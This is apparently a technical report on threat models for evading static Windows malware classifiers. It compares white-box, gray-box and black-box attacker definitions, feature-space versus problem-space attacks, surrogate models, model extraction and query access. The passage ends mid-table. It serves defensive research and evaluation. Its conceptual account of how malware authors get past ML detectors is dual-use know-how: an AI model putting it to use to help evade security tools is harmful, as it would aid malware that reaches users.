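# Gray-Box Threat Models for Attacks on Static Malware Classifiers: What the Attacker Knows About Scores, Features and Training Data

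## Static malware classifiers and the parts of a threat model

A static malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a file malicious or benign from its contents, without running it. Antivirus companies adopted these models because new malware arrives faster than analysts can write signatures, the fixed byte patterns that identify known samples. Many studies measure how easily malware authors could evade the models. The results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the attacker: whether the attacker sees the classifier's numerical output or only its verdict, knows which properties of a file it measures, or has data similar to its training data. A threat model is a written statement of these assumptions. Gray-box threat models describe attackers who have some of this information but not all of it.

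### One file's path to a verdict

A Windows program x is stored in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the format's layout from front to back. The file begins with a small DOS program, kept for backward compatibility. The headers come next, with metadata about the program and the information Windows needs to load it. They are followed by a table of the file's sections and then the sections themselves, which hold the compiled code and other content. A static classifier reads the file purely as data, without executing it.

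The first step is feature extraction. A function φ takes the file and returns a list of n numbers, the feature vector φ(x). *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), a study of what static classifiers rely on, extracts nine families of features, among them header fields, properties of the sections, the system functions that the program imports, text strings, and short runs of bytes or of machine instructions. The trained model f then turns the vector into a score, f(φ(x)), which here runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning "more likely malicious". Last comes a comparison with a threshold τ:

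x → φ(x) → f(φ(x)) → malicious if f(φ(x)) ≥ τ, otherwise benign

Recent work on evasion, such as *PhantomCall* (2026) and *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), uses this notation with small differences in lettering.

In many classifiers, engineers who know the PE format choose φ by hand. EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million PE files, includes a φ of this kind. Other classifiers take the raw bytes, so φ does little more than copy the file into a list of numbers, and the model learns useful features during training. The raw-byte approach has no clear advantage in accuracy. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reports that EMBER's creators trained both kinds on the same files. A model built from decision trees, using the hand-designed features and default settings, slightly outperformed MalConv,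 a neural network that reads raw bytes.

Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated and instrumented environment, and classifies it by its recorded behaviour. This can expose things that static analysis misses, such as code that unpacks itself in memory or a payload that the program downloads later. But it is slower. Ponte and colleagues report that it takes several seconds per file, compared with fractions of a second for a static model. Some malware also detects the sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour there. Static features have a different weakness. *Beyond the Wrapper* points out that many PE metadata fields reflect the compiler and build tools more than any malicious intent. If a classifier's score depends on properties that don't affect what the program does, an attacker can change those properties and keep the program's behaviour, and most of the evasion literature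 studies attacks of this kind.

Commercial products usually check signatures first, then run a static model, then dynamic analysis, and vendors keep the details secret. A file that evades the static classifier may therefore still be detected at a later stage.

### Where the threshold comes from

The defender picks τ, usually by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that the classifier labels malicious, and the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that it detects.

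Suppose a company runs its classifier on 10,000 benign files that were not used in training, and will tolerate false alarms on 1% of them, or 100 files. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold τ at the hundredth, say 0.62, so that exactly 100 benign files score at or above τ, barring ties. The company then scores 1,000 malicious files and finds 960 of them at 0.62 or higher, a detection rate of 96%. But customers who open a million harmless files a day would see 10,000 false alarms a day, so the company cuts the tolerated rate to 0.1%. This raises τ to the tenth-highest benign score, say 0.91, and only 880 of the malicious files still reach it. Detection falls to 88%, although the model has not changed.

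If an attacker alters a malicious file so that its score drops from 0.97 to 0.75, the classifier still detects it with τ at 0.62 but misses it with τ at 0.91. An evasion rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the false-positive rate at the threshold used.

Raising the threshold lowers the detection rate more for some models than for others. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) compared a support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a single learned boundary, and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Both had high detection rates at 1% false positives on test files from the same pool as the training data. At 0.1%, the support vector machine's detection rate dropped markedly. The signature rules placed in front of the models flagged 0.96% of the benign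 test files, and changing τ could not lower that rate because the rules have no threshold.

Some systems use two thresholds. In OBELISK, the experimental detector that Ponte and colleagues built for their 2026 paper, the static model classifies a file as benign if its score is at most a small number δ and as malicious if the score is at least 1 − δ. Files with scores in between go to the sandbox. An attacker who lowers a file's score from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the static verdict from malicious to undecided, but the file still has to get past the sandbox.

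### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

Evasion means changing a malicious file so that a trained classifier labels it benign but the file still does its work. The attacker alters x and leaves φ, f and τ unchanged. NIST (2025) places evasion at the deployment stage, after training has finished, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, or in some versions tampers with the model itself, so that the defender ends up with a worse f. NIST calls model theft "model extraction" and classes it as a breach of privacy. The attacker seeks information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters, and need not change any verdicts.

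However, stealing a model can help an attacker evade it. One attacker in Ponte and colleagues' 2026 paper extracts the static model from security software installed on an ordinary computer and attacks the copy in private before sending files to the real system. In a threat model for evasion, this kind of theft is treated as part of what the attacker already knows.

Most work on malware classifiers leaves poisoning out. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, explain that poisoning gets less scrutiny because researchers think attackers are unlikely to reach the training data. That assumption could be wrong for a particular vendor, and NIST notes that researchers have demonstrated poisoning against malware classifiers. Researchers who rule poisoning out of a study should at least say so.

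### Goal, knowledge, abilities, limits

A usable threat model has four parts. The goal defines what counts as success. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about φ, f, τ and the training data. Abilities are what the attacker can do, such as changing their own files or submitting a file to the classifier and reading the answer (a query). Limits are what the attacker cannot do or lacks the resources to do. Authors divide these parts differently, and many include limits under abilities, but the content is much the same.

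*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) states its assumptions more plainly than most papers on static PE classifiers. The table lists them beside those for the attacker with the stolen model.

| | Song and colleagues | Ponte and colleagues, stolen static model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier labels a malicious PE file benign | The whole detection system labels a malicious PE file benign |
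| Knowledge | Nothing about the classifier's internals | The static model's parameters, but not the thresholds, nor the fact that signatures filter files first |
| Abilities | Change own files; submit them and observe the result | Change own files; try them out on the stolen model |
| Limits | No access to training; a limited number of attempts; the malicious function must survive | No access to training; the program's function must survive |

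The attacker's goal can be more ambitious than in either column. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who accepts any benign verdict from one who wants the malware to pass for a particular kind of harmless software, such as an office application. The distinction disappears if the classifier outputs only "malicious" or "benign".

The entry about thresholds in the right-hand column matters because an attacker who holds f but not τ can compute every score exactly and still not know when to stop modifying a file. Ponte and colleagues' attacker guesses τ by choosing the threshold that gives 1% false positives on an outside collection of files. In the example above, an attacker whose own benign files put that threshold at 0.80 would accept a score of 0.75, but a defender with τ at 0.62 would catch the file.

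The 2026 paper also shows why it is useful to write the parts down separately. It defines four attackers with the same goal and the same ability to change files. One knows nothing about the system's internals, another has the signatures, another has the static model, and the last has both. Since only their knowledge differs, a difference in success is evidence of how much the knowledge helps, at least for that system and those attacks. Better-informed attackers evaded the system more effectively.

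Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge in a threat model as white-box, black-box or gray-box. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between, and papers define it differently. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training data. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to understand the worst case.

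The terms black-box, gray-box and white-box are less informative about an attacker's abilities. Song and colleagues count an attacker as black-box whether the classifier returns a score or only a label, though the two situations differ greatly. If the threshold τ is 0.62 and a change lowers a file's score from 0.97 to 0.75, an attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "malicious" both times.

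### Feature vectors and working files

So far the attacker has changed the file x. Much of the research changes the vector φ(x) instead, because that is far easier. The set of possible vectors is the feature space, and the set of real files is the problem space. A feature-space attack looks for a list of changes δ such that

f(φ(x) + δ) < τ

For many models, an attacker who knows f can find such a δ by using gradients to compute which small changes to the numbers lower the score fastest. This method works well against image classifiers because almost any small change to the pixels gives another image.

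With programs, some feature vectors don't correspond to any possible file. Suppose that two of the features are the number of functions a program imports by name and the total number of letters in those names. A vector that combines forty imported functions with zero letters may get a very low score, but no file has that vector. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. So even when a suitable file could exist, an attacker usually can't compute it from the vector, or push the gradient back through φ to learn which part of the file to change.

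Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out the relation between the two spaces. A problem-space attack looks for a transformation T of the file itself such that

f(φ(T(x))) < τ, and T(x) still does what x did

The vector of the new file is seldom the one the attacker aimed at. It comes out as

φ(T(x)) = φ(x) + δ + η

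where η collects what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features: changes that nobody wanted but that the program needs in order to remain a valid program. Adding a call to some function, for instance, means supplying valid parameters and whatever else the call depends on, and all of that moves other features. An attacker might aim for a vector that scores 0.40, build the file, and find that it scores 0.66, on the wrong side of 0.62. The side effects can also help the attacker, and in general nobody can compute them in advance. If δ was already the best possible change in feature space, however, the real file can at most equal its result.

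By their first theorem, a working evasive file exists only if some permitted change δ to the features brings the score under the threshold. Such a δ is necessary for evasion but not sufficient, because there may be no working file with the changed features. Proving that no permitted δ exists would rule out working evasive files, provided that the rules for what is permitted do not exclude feature vectors that real files can have. A search that fails to find a δ is much weaker evidence. A second theorem guarantees that a working file exists for a given δ if the attacker knows transformations that realise every permitted feature change exactly while keeping the file valid. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally do not.

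Classifiers that read raw bytes reduce one part of this problem, because any string of bytes is a file. But the file may no longer work, since changing a single byte can break the PE format or destroy the malicious function, as Song and colleagues observe. Changes to malware therefore have to keep it working but don't have to be small, unlike changes to images, which people must not notice.

Researchers vary in how strictly they check that a modified file still works. *Learning to Look Benign* separates three outcomes: the file satisfies the format specification but does not run, it runs but no longer does anything malicious, or it keeps its full function. Only the last meets the definition of evasion. Proving that two programs behave identically is impossible in general, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour as passing a stated set of tests. Readers therefore need to know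 which tests the file passed. Pierazzi and colleagues also say that the altered program should look plausible to a human analyst and survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Feature-space studies remain common. Pierazzi and colleagues found that roughly 40 of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years dealt with malware, and that many of the 40 studied attacks only in the feature space. A more recent paper, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), represents each EMBER sample by 30 standardised numbers and limits how much an attack may change them. This limit keeps the new vector near the original but does not guarantee that a program with the new vector exists.

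Some evidence suggests that the gap can be small. *PAD* (2023), which proposes a defence for malware detectors, reports from preliminary experiments that side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks in one set of Android features. It also cites earlier work in which attackers mapped their changes back to files only approximately. The files' feature vectors differed from the intended ones, but the files still evaded anti-malware scanners. A feature-space result may therefore be a fair guide to the real threat, depending on the features and the available transformations, but an Android result does not settle the question for PE files. The direct check is to produce the changed files, confirm that they still run and behave as before, extract their features again and compare the new scores with τ.

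## What white-box, gray-box and black-box mean, and how to describe an attacker more exactly

Papers usually label an attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies these labels to malware classifiers and defines them much as NIST does. A black-box attacker knows only what the classifier's answers to queries reveal, a white-box attacker knows everything, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The paper gives the training set and the feature definitions as examples of what a gray-box attacker might know.

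The training set and the feature definitions are different kinds of information, and an attacker can have either one without the other. Attackers therefore don't fall into a single order from least to most informed, although the definitions above imply that they do.

### Five gray-box attackers

Five sources show how widely the meaning of "gray-box" varies. Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery*, prepare evasive malware on a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker trains locally to stand in for the target. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, propose a defence that monitors the sequence of queries for signs of an attack. Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, describes MAGMA, a detector in which several copies of a language model classify a program by comparing its code with stored examples of malicious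 functions. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises a study in which the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of its own models. The survey by Aryal and colleagues gives a general definition of "gray-box". Each row of the table describes an attacker that the source calls gray-box.

| | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boutsikas and colleagues | The features, and how the defender preprocesses them | The algorithm, the training data and all verdicts |
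| Rashid and Such | The training data, the feature representation, statistics of the features across the data, and hard labels from queries | The model's parameters and configuration |
| Kaspersky | The features, which the software computes on the user's own machine | The model, which runs on the company's servers |
| Aryal and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, plus accuracy or other performance figures | The model's internal structure |
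| Karbab | The architecture, and a label and confidence value for each query | The weights, the prompts and the stored examples |

Boutsikas and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who knows only the output label. Their gray-box attacker knows the features but gets no labels, as can happen when the classifier is part of an organisation's internal defences and outsiders cannot submit files to it. This gray-box attacker does not really sit between white-box and black-box, because it lacks the labels that the black-box attacker has.

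Aryal and colleagues draw the boundary differently, treating gray-box as a type of black-box attack in which the attacker also knows how well the model performs. Performance figures alone are almost no help in deciding how to change a particular file, but they can be useful in combination with other knowledge. In Ponte and colleagues' 2026 paper, the attacker with the stolen model had to guess the threshold τ by assuming a false-positive rate of 1%. A leaked confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong verdicts for each class, would have given that attacker a measured rate.

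Kaspersky's white-box and gray-box scenarios differ in where the model runs. If the detector is part of the program on the customer's computer, an attacker can recover it by reverse engineering. Kaspersky mentions researchers who reported doing this with the Cylance antivirus product. If the customer's computer only extracts the features and sends them to the company, the attacker can study φ but not f. An attacker who installs such a product can presumably also see the returned verdicts, which would give them more information than Boutsikas and colleagues' attacker has.

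Rashid and Such assume the most access to data of the five, giving their attacker the same training data as the defender, a situation they compare to a leak. Karbab's attacker has no such data but sees a confidence value with every label. A vendor who says its classifier "withstands gray-box attacks" could mean any of these five attackers.

### Black-box attackers who know some of the features

The black-box label is not much more reliable. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) calls its attack on a PE classifier black-box because the attacker sees only verdicts and does not know the model's type, architecture or training set. But the paper also assumes that the attacker can guess some of the features, because many static classifiers use similar properties of PE files.

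That is a fair argument, but it means that their black-box attacker knows more about the features than Aryal and colleagues' gray-box attacker does. In the experiment the overlap was complete, because the substitute model that Rosenberg and colleagues trained for the attacker took the same 2,381 EMBER features as the target. The paper also reports that classifiers with different subsets of features tend to rely on similar features.

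Even attackers described as having zero knowledge know something. Rashid and Such include a "zero-knowledge black-box attacker" who can observe only the predictions but has some idea of the kind of feature extraction involved, such as the static analysis that a malware classifier might use. This assumption would be hard to drop entirely, because anyone trying to evade a malware classifier knows at least that it classifies malware.

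An attacker with the same access to scores could also be labeled black-box, gray-box or white-box, depending on the paper. Song and colleagues count an attacker who sees scores as black-box. Karbab treats seeing them as part of a gray-box setting. Rosenberg and colleagues write that attacks using the score rely on "white-box knowledge of the confidence score".

Researchers can even disagree about what a single published attack requires. Xu and colleagues evaded classifiers of malicious PDF files with a genetic algorithm, which produces many variants of a file and favours those with better scores. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, write that Xu and colleagues' attacker needs access only to the raw data, before feature extraction. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the same attack requires knowledge of the classifier's features. Stating what the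 attacker knows about each part of the classifier would leave less room for such disagreement, and several researchers have proposed formats for doing so.

### Features, training set and classifier

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, divided a classifier into three components: the feature set F, the training dataset T, and the classification algorithm with its parameters, C. They rate the attacker's knowledge of each component as high or low. A scenario's name consists of the letters for which knowledge is high, and O stands for low knowledge of everything. This gives 2³ = 8 scenarios:

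O, F, T, C, FT, FC, TC, FTC

An attacker's knowledge can be rated high even if it is incomplete. Šrndić and Laskov call knowledge high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, and they say that there is no strict criterion. Their target was PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files by reading their raw bytes. PDFrate's creators had described 135 of its 202 features in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov rated feature knowledge as high, although the other third of the features remained unknown.

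They tested only the four scenarios that include F. An attacker without feature knowledge would have to deduce the features from the classifier's answers, or measure directly how sensitive the classifier is to changes in a file, and they knew of no technique for either. (Song and colleagues' later attack on PE classifiers does work without knowledge of the internals.) For the four scenarios they explain what each piece of knowledge makes possible:

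- In scenario F, the attacker can make a malicious file resemble files that the target labels benign. Alternatively, they can collect their own malicious and benign files, train a surrogate model and prepare the attack on that.
- In FT, the attacker can imitate the benign files that the defender actually used for training. The surrogate model also approximates the target more closely.
- In FC, the attacker knows which type of model to train, but this is worth little without suitable data to train it on.
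- In FTC, the attacker can reproduce the classifier offline and submit a file only after it evades the copy.

The FC case shows that the advantages of knowing each component don't simply add up. Knowing the algorithm helps an attacker with no data only a little, but it may help an attacker with the right data a lot. In the experiment, adding T and C to F lowered the scores only a little further.

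The scheme's main weakness is that it has no letter for queries. Šrndić and Laskov do discuss them, noting that an attacker who can probe the target can check which benign files it accepts, at the risk of being noticed. But an attacker who can read the score of any file they like, and knows nothing else, still falls under O, as does an attacker who has no information.

### FAIL, and two questions for attack papers

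Suciu and colleagues propose a scheme with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. It covers poisoning as well as evasion. They give a definition for each dimension and questions to help researchers apply it:

- Features: the set R of features that the attacker knows. Which features could the defender keep secret, and could the attacker obtain their exact values?
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm A′ that the attacker uses to prepare the attack. Does the attacker know the class of algorithm, the training procedure or the parameters?
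- Instances: the labelled training samples S′ available to the attacker. Do they include all of the defender's training set, part of it or none, and are they enough to train a robust classifier?
- Leverage: the set W of features that the attacker can modify. Which ones are these, and what side effects do the modifications have?

The prime marks on A′ and S′ show that the attacker's algorithm and data may differ from the defender's. When they do, the attacker relies on transfer, meaning that a file prepared against the surrogate model also evades the target.

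Leverage is the ability to change features rather than a kind of knowledge, but it belongs in the scheme because it limits how useful knowledge is to the attacker. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial detector with a publicly known architecture, private data and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. One undisclosed feature might be the file's reputation score. Suppose that changing every feature the attacker can modify would lower the file's score from 0.97 to 0.55 if reputation played no part. A bad reputation, which the attacker can't change, could still keep the actual score at 0.70, above a threshold τ of 0.62.

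The sets R and W can also differ in the other direction. An attacker may alter a feature without knowing that it exists, by changing something else in the file that the feature depends on. Keeping a feature secret therefore doesn't stop the attacker from changing it, although it makes the effect of the change harder to predict.

Suciu and colleagues list query limits separately from the four dimensions, as a constraint under the attacker's budget. They also use the colour labels more narrowly than other authors. In their questionnaire, gray-box refers only to the algorithm dimension and means partial information about the class of algorithm or the architecture of an ensemble (a group of models that decide together).

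To find unstated assumptions in earlier work, they ask two questions about each attack paper, once for every dimension:

1. Does the threat model specify the limits of the attacker along this dimension?
2. Do the experiments evaluate the attack along this dimension?

A paper can pass the first question and fail the second, for example by stating that the attacker has only part of the training data but never testing how much the missing part matters. Sometimes "irrelevant" is a valid answer. An attack that uses the target's exact parameters doesn't need the training set, so a paper on such an attack doesn't have to discuss it.

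Suciu and colleagues examined nine attacks this way, five at test time and four during training. The descriptions of four attacks left out features, and the descriptions of six left out leverage. Those six were four of the test-time attacks and two training-time attacks that poisoned a support vector machine and a neural network. The remaining test-time attack, by Xu and colleagues on PDF classifiers, came with stated limits on which features the attacker could modify. Leaving out leverage may do little harm in work on images, where an attacker can usually set every pixel, but in work on malware it hides the hardest part of the problem.

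The same questions can be applied to later papers, such as the one by Boutsikas and colleagues. They cover the algorithm dimension well, stating that the attacker doesn't know the target's algorithm and testing this by using a decision-tree surrogate to attack a neural network. On features, they state that the attacker knows them all, and they test no weaker case. On instances, they state that the attacker doesn't know the training data, and they train the surrogate on different samples, but both sets come from the EMBER collection. On leverage, they limit how often the attacker may make certain changes. However, they simulate the changes on recorded features and assume that the malware would still work, leaving the check to future work. The term "gray-box" doesn't convey that their attacker knows every feature, has data closely related to the target's, and makes changes that haven't been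 tested on working malware.

Suciu and colleagues also ask whether a defence relies on secrecy along a given dimension, and whether it makes attacks harder there by limiting what the attacker can do. Hiding some of the features, for example, relies on secrecy. That protection disappears if the attacker learns the features, so the defence is only as credible as the assumption about what attackers can find out.

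### Knowledge as a tuple

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli use a more compact notation in *Wild Patterns* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning. They write the attacker's knowledge as an ordered list:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

Here D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and w the parameters that training produced. (Elsewhere in this report, f means the trained model, which corresponds to f and w together here.) A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an estimate or substitute. A white-box attacker has θ = (D, X, f, w). The attacker in Boutsikas and colleagues' paper has the true features and substitutes for everything else, so θ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

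Unlike Šrndić and Laskov's scheme, the tuple separates the algorithm from its trained parameters, which is useful for malware classifiers. If a vendor announces that it uses gradient-boosted trees, an attacker learns f but not w. An attacker who extracts the model from installed software gets w directly and may no longer need D. Both attackers might be rated C in the three-letter scheme, though only the second can compute the target's scores.

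The hats are not very precise, because D̂ could be a million files from the source the defender used or a few hundred from somewhere else. Like the three-letter scheme, the tuple also doesn't describe queries.

### Feedback, queries and the quality of data

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) fill both gaps. They reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that the label covered very different assumptions, and sorted the attacks along four dimensions.

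A description of an attacker should first state whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's classifier. Even with access, the provider's rules, the price of queries or the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion may limit the number of queries.

The next dimension is feedback, which can be a hard label, the confidence scores of the k most likely classes, or the scores of all classes. For a classifier that only distinguishes malicious from benign, there are just two levels, a hard label or a score, if the two confidence values add up to one. An attacker who sees 0.97 for "malicious" then knows that the value for "benign" is 0.03.

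The other two dimensions concern the data the attacker starts with. Quality measures how far its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely. Suya and colleagues compare distributions instead of individual samples, so data from the same underlying source overlaps completely even if the two sets share no samples. Quantity is either sufficient or insufficient for training a useful model. Suya and colleagues don't specify how much data is sufficient, because "useful" depends on the application.

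By this standard, Boutsikas and colleagues gave their attacker high-quality data. They trained the target on the 599,718 samples in the training portion of EMBER-2018, and the surrogate on part of the 199,800-sample test portion. The attacker has none of the defender's samples, but their two sources overlap almost completely. A real attacker who collects malware and harmless programs independently would probably draw on sources that overlap only partly with the defender's.

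This taxonomy has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations if having no query access counts as a fourth level alongside the three kinds of feedback. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since large amounts of somewhat similar data are easy to get and the target's private data isn't. Their search covered image classifiers up to 2023, so the gap may be different for malware.

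The taxonomy has no dimension for feature knowledge because image classifiers mostly learn from pixels, which everyone can see. This would be a serious omission for PE classifiers with hand-designed features. The table compares the three schemes that rate the attacker's knowledge of each component separately or go beyond a simple tuple of components.

| | Šrndić and Laskov | FAIL | Suya and colleagues |
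|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of features | High or low | The set of known features | No entry |
| Training data | High or low | The labelled samples available | Overlap, and whether the quantity is sufficient |
| Algorithm and parameters | High or low, as one item | The algorithm that the attacker uses | No main entry; pretrained models as a sub-category |
| Ability to change features | Discussed under F | The set of modifiable features | No entry |
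| Form of the feedback | No entry | No entry | Hard label, top k scores or all scores |
| Queries | No entry | Part of the budget | Available or not |

A description of an attacker on a static malware classifier should cover all six rows. For instance, the gray-box attacker in Rashid and Such's paper knows the feature representation and has the defender's training data, but does not know the model's parameters. The attacker can change the feature vector as long as the malware keeps its function. The attacker receives hard labels as feedback and can submit thousands of queries, from several accounts if necessary. The description should also include the fact that the attacker doesn't know a defence is monitoring the queries, although none of the schemes has a row for this. Of the three attackers that Rashid and Such define, only the white-box one knows about the monitoring.

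### Two attackers, neither of them stronger

Such a description allows attackers to be compared, but it does not always show which one is stronger. Suppose one attacker, the data holder, has an exact copy of the defender's training files and labels but cannot query the target. Another attacker, the querier, can submit any number of files and read each score but has no other information. Both have partial information, so a paper could call either gray-box. Li and colleagues' definition would make the querier black-box, but that label does not determine which attacker is the greater threat to the defender.

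Imagine first that the defender has trained a common type of decision-tree model, with default settings, on a published feature set. The data holder guesses this, trains the same kind of model on the same data and obtains a close copy. Suppose too that the attacker can make 200 different changes to a file, that one particular combination of three brings the score below τ, and that every other combination of up to three leaves it at 0.97. The data holder can find the right combination by inspecting the trees in the copy. The querier sees 0.97 again and again. There are

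(200 × 199 × 198) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,313,400

combinations of three changes, and at one query per second it would take about 15 days to try them all. The data holder may succeed with the first file submitted.

Suppose the defender's model also uses a secret feature, computed from information outside the training files, that the data holder's copy lacks. A modified file scores 0.40 on the copy and 0.75 on the target, where τ is 0.62. The data holder believes the attack is ready and learns otherwise only when the target detects the malware. The querier sees the 0.75, keeps trying, and may eventually reach 0.58.

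So the data holder does better against one classifier and the querier against another. This assumes a realistic threat model, in which "unlimited" queries means only that the defender sets no cap. The attacker's time is still finite, and the defender may retrain the model during the attack. With unlimited time as well, the querier could submit every file that the rules permit and would find an evasive one if any existed, so it would be at least as strong as the data holder against any fixed classifier.

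Attackers with the same goal form a partial order, which means that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. Attacker B is at least as strong as attacker A if B has everything that A has, in every row of the description. Rashid and Such's gray-box attacker is at least as strong as Boutsikas and colleagues' if the two face the same target and can make the same changes, because both know the features and Rashid and Such's also has the training data and verdicts. Rashid and Such's attacker and Karbab's can't be ranked, even against a common target, because the first has the defender's data but sees only labels, while the second sees confidence values but has no data.

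Unranked pairs are common even in a simple scheme. Šrndić and Laskov's eight scenarios form 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one scenario's letters include all of the other's, so the ranking is clear. The other nine pairs have no ranking, including FT and FC, two of the four scenarios they tested. Adding rows or finer levels allows more such pairs. Even the possibilities within a single row may not have a ranking. An attacker might hold a tenth of the defender's exact training set or a much larger collection of similar files, and which is better depends on the target and the attack method.

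### When security against a stronger attacker covers a weaker one

Where the ranking exists, a better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information and do what a less informed one would have done. A classifier that withstands the best possible white-box attack should therefore withstand every gray-box attacker too, and the defender can skip the weaker cases.

Li and colleagues work out a version of this for changes in the feature space. The gray-box attacker trains a surrogate model and chooses a change δ̂ to the feature vector that does the most damage there, subject to a limit on its size, ‖δ̂‖ ≤ ε. The attacker then applies δ̂ to the target. Let L be the target's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is for a given file. Li and colleagues show that the change in the loss satisfies

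|ΔL| ≤ ε · max ‖∇L‖

where the maximum covers all feature vectors within distance ε of the original and the norm of the gradient ∇L is the one that matches the limit on δ̂. The idea is that the loss can't change by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope along the way. The surrogate model does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds however good or bad the surrogate is.

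The comparison with the white-box attacker is simpler still. The best white-box attack is by definition the permitted change that raises the target's loss the most. The gray-box attacker's δ̂ is one of the permitted changes, so it cannot raise the loss further. The same holds for scores and real files. If M is the set of working files that an attacker may produce from the malicious file x, then the lowest score anyone can reach is

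s* = the minimum of f(φ(x′)) over all files x′ in M

If s* is at or above τ, no attacker confined to M can evade the classifier, whatever they know.

But researchers rarely know s*. They run a particular algorithm and report the score where it stopped. Suppose τ is 0.62 and s* is 0.41. A white-box test with one algorithm might stop at 0.70, and the researchers would report that the classifier withstood a white-box attack. A gray-box attacker with a surrogate model and a different method might still reach 0.55 and evade the classifier. Neither score can be below s*, but the argument doesn't determine which of the two is lower.

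An attack can fail even when the attacker knows the model well. Gradient methods can get stuck at a point where every small step makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest starting the search from several random points and keeping the best result, which helps but does not guarantee a good solution. Decision trees pose a more basic problem because their output jumps from one value to another instead of varying smoothly. An ordinary gradient attack therefore has no useful slope to follow, even if the attacker knows every parameter of the model. A cruder method that tries changes and checks the verdict can still work.

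Suya and colleagues measured such a reversal on image classifiers. They compared attacks that aim to make the target assign a chosen wrong label. Two of the attacks used the confidence value of the top class and were allowed up to 100,000 queries. One was the best published attack for this kind of feedback. The other, which Suya and colleagues had adapted themselves, clearly beat it. But a third attack, SignFlip, mostly beat both, even though it uses only hard labels and so gets less feedback.

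Confidence values did not harm the attackers, who could have ignored them and run SignFlip. The best attack with confidence values is therefore at least as good as SignFlip. The experiment reveals a shortcoming in the two algorithms, which researchers had studied much less than attacks that use other kinds of feedback. Someone who tested a classifier only against those two could have wrongly concluded that it was safe from attackers who see only labels.

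Researchers can make a related mistake when they compare attacks. Suya and colleagues found papers that tested a new attack against older ones designed for attackers with less information. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the surrogate models that the new one already had, and the paper's claim that the new attack performed better no longer held. The original comparison had mixed the effect of a better algorithm with the effect of better information.

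A proof that s* is at or above τ would avoid these problems, but it would apply only to the files it covers. M. Li and colleagues' bound also assumes the same limit ε for both attackers. A white-box test that permits only small changes therefore provides little evidence about a gray-box attacker who accepts large ones, and malware authors have no general reason to keep changes small. Karbab excludes some of the heaviest transformations from the threat model for MAGMA, including rewriting the entire malicious payload to run on a custom virtual machine. Results obtained under that threat model would not cover an attacker who used these transformations, even one who knew less about MAGMA than Karbab's attacker does.

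## Knowledge of the features

Most gray-box attackers in the literature know the features. *Android HIV* (2018), a study of attacks on Android malware classifiers, defines four attackers, who differ in whether they have the training set and whether they can query the target. All four have the feature set, which the paper calls a widely adopted base assumption. But "knowing the features" can mean anything from having a rough idea that the classifier looks at imported functions to having a working copy of φ. In one experiment described below, an attack got 85% of the malware past the target with exact knowledge of the features and 30% with rougher knowledge.

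### Four kinds of knowledge and one ability

The table separates five things that papers tend to conflate. The examples come from EMBER's 2,381 features, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe group by group.

| | Example |
|---|---|
| The kind of feature | The classifier looks at the libraries and functions that a program imports |
| The exact list | 1,280 features describe imports, 256 of them for library names and 1,024 for function names |
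| How the values are computed and scaled | A hash function assigns each function name to one of the 1,024 positions |
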